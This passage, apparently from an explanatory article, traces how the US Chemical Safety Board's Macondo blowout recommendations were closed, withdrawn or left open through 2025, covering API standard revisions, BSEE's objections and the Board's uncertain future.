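API revised Standard 53, and the fifth edition requires crews to test the deadman system when they first attach the blowout preventer to the wellhead, and to test the high-pressure circuits that close the shear rams every 90 days. In 2021, the CSB accepted this as meeting R4. This is an improvement because the miswired valve at Macondo was in one of those circuits. But a test would have exposed the fault only if it powered both of the valve's coils, and the fault could still go undetected in a whole-system test.

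API's revision of Recommended Practice 75, published in December 2019, satisfied the Board on workforce involvement, the oversight of contractors and the division of responsibilities. In July 2022 the CSB found that it still fell short on five points:

- human factors
- the duties of company directors
- leading and lagging indicators
- ALARP or a similar target
- the hierarchy of controls, which ranks safety measures by how effective they are

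The Board therefore left R5 open. It also left R3 open that day, but closed it in June 2025 because of the same edition and the work of the Center for Offshore Safety, an industry body that API founded after the accident. The centre authorises auditors, publishes guidance and collects safety indicators from companies. *Board Action Report* (Messer, 2025) records the Board's view that the new edition captured the lessons of Macondo in different terms. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 decision, because R3 also asked for ALARP and for indicators.

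There is a similar gap in guidance on human factors. The CSB withdrew R6 in 2019 because R5 and R16 would cover the same subject, but both are still open.

The American Petroleum Institute (API) had objected to the Board's approach from the start. The Board presented its first two volumes at a meeting in June 2014. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *API*, API adviser Holly Hopkins complained in comments prepared for the meeting that Volume 2 concentrated on the blowout preventer and ignored the wider system that keeps a well safe. The later volumes largely addressed that complaint. In *Following Through* (2020), API maintained that industry and government had together "taken great strides" since the accident.

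### BSEE's objections

BSEE argued that several recommendations were outside its powers. In 2017 it wrote that the law gave it no authority over labour relations or retaliation by employers, and that its rules already required companies to consult workers and let them stop unsafe work. The Board debated recommendation R15 at two public meetings and then withdrew it. The Board concluded that it had probably sent the recommendation to the wrong agency, and promised to pursue the aim in other ways.

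Before the decision, Workplace Fairness' *Deepwater Horizon* asked whether the Board was preparing to retreat on worker participation. The CSB's *Final Statement on Reconsidering R15* pointed to a possible answer to BSEE's objection. In R11 to R13, the Board had told the Interior Secretary to ask Congress for any powers the department lacked, and it could have revised R15 in the same way.

BSEE was less convincing when it refused to write guidance for company directors and suggested that financial regulators or trade associations do it instead. The Board replied that financial regulators do not deal with safety and that nobody needs enforcement powers to publish advice. BSEE had already issued advice on safety culture, so it could presumably have done the same for directors. The Board recorded BSEE's response as unacceptable and said it would write the guidance itself.

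On staffing, BSEE won approval to pay people in many critical jobs 35 per cent above the basic rate. But it told the Board that expertise in process safety was "not applicable", because offshore companies follow SEMS and not Process Safety Management. Process Safety Management is a US rule for onshore plants, but process safety in general is central to BSEE's job. The Board still closed recommendation R13.

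### The Board gives up its central demand

The June 2025 votes ended the Board's campaign for a safety case. Messer, the Board's acting general counsel, wrote that R11 was closed because nobody in discussions with BSEE could show that a safety case would make drilling safer overall, or that SEMS, "if properly implemented", would have failed to prevent the Macondo accident. For R1, Messer added that the US regulatory framework and the size of the offshore industry made the change infeasible for BSEE.

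The first reason is partly convincing. Major blowouts are so rare that a country can go many years without one, whether its system is good or bad. Accident records are also hard to compare between countries because the wells, water depths and companies differ. Annual counts of smaller losses of well control give more data, but they also rise and fall with the amount of drilling. The Board had already acknowledged in 2016 that no system would prevent all accidents.

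The argument about SEMS is weaker. BP and Transocean already had demanding risk policies in 2010 and did not apply them at Macondo. A rule they could meet by matching those policies to a list of headings would not obviously have made them do so. Implementing the policies properly might have prevented the accident, but the Board had recommended ALARP documents and a stronger regulator because it doubted that companies would do this without them. Messer's memo cites no new evidence against that view.

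The memo credits BSEE with five major sets of rules since the accident. It appears to misdate one of them, because the "2019" rule that it says introduced real-time monitoring matches the 2016 rule. For R12, the CSB accepted better inspector training and certification instead of a review of companies' major hazard documents. Without R11, companies had no such documents to submit.

All three members voted to close R11. None of them had been among the four members named on the 2016 report.

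The Board's future is uncertain. The 2026 federal budget proposal would have closed it, but it was still operating when Maui News published *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* in June 2026. *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026), published the same month, discussed the plan alongside a chemical tank failure in Longview, Washington. Only a Board vote can close a recommendation, and if the Board is eliminated, nobody will be left to press API and BSEE on the two that remain open.
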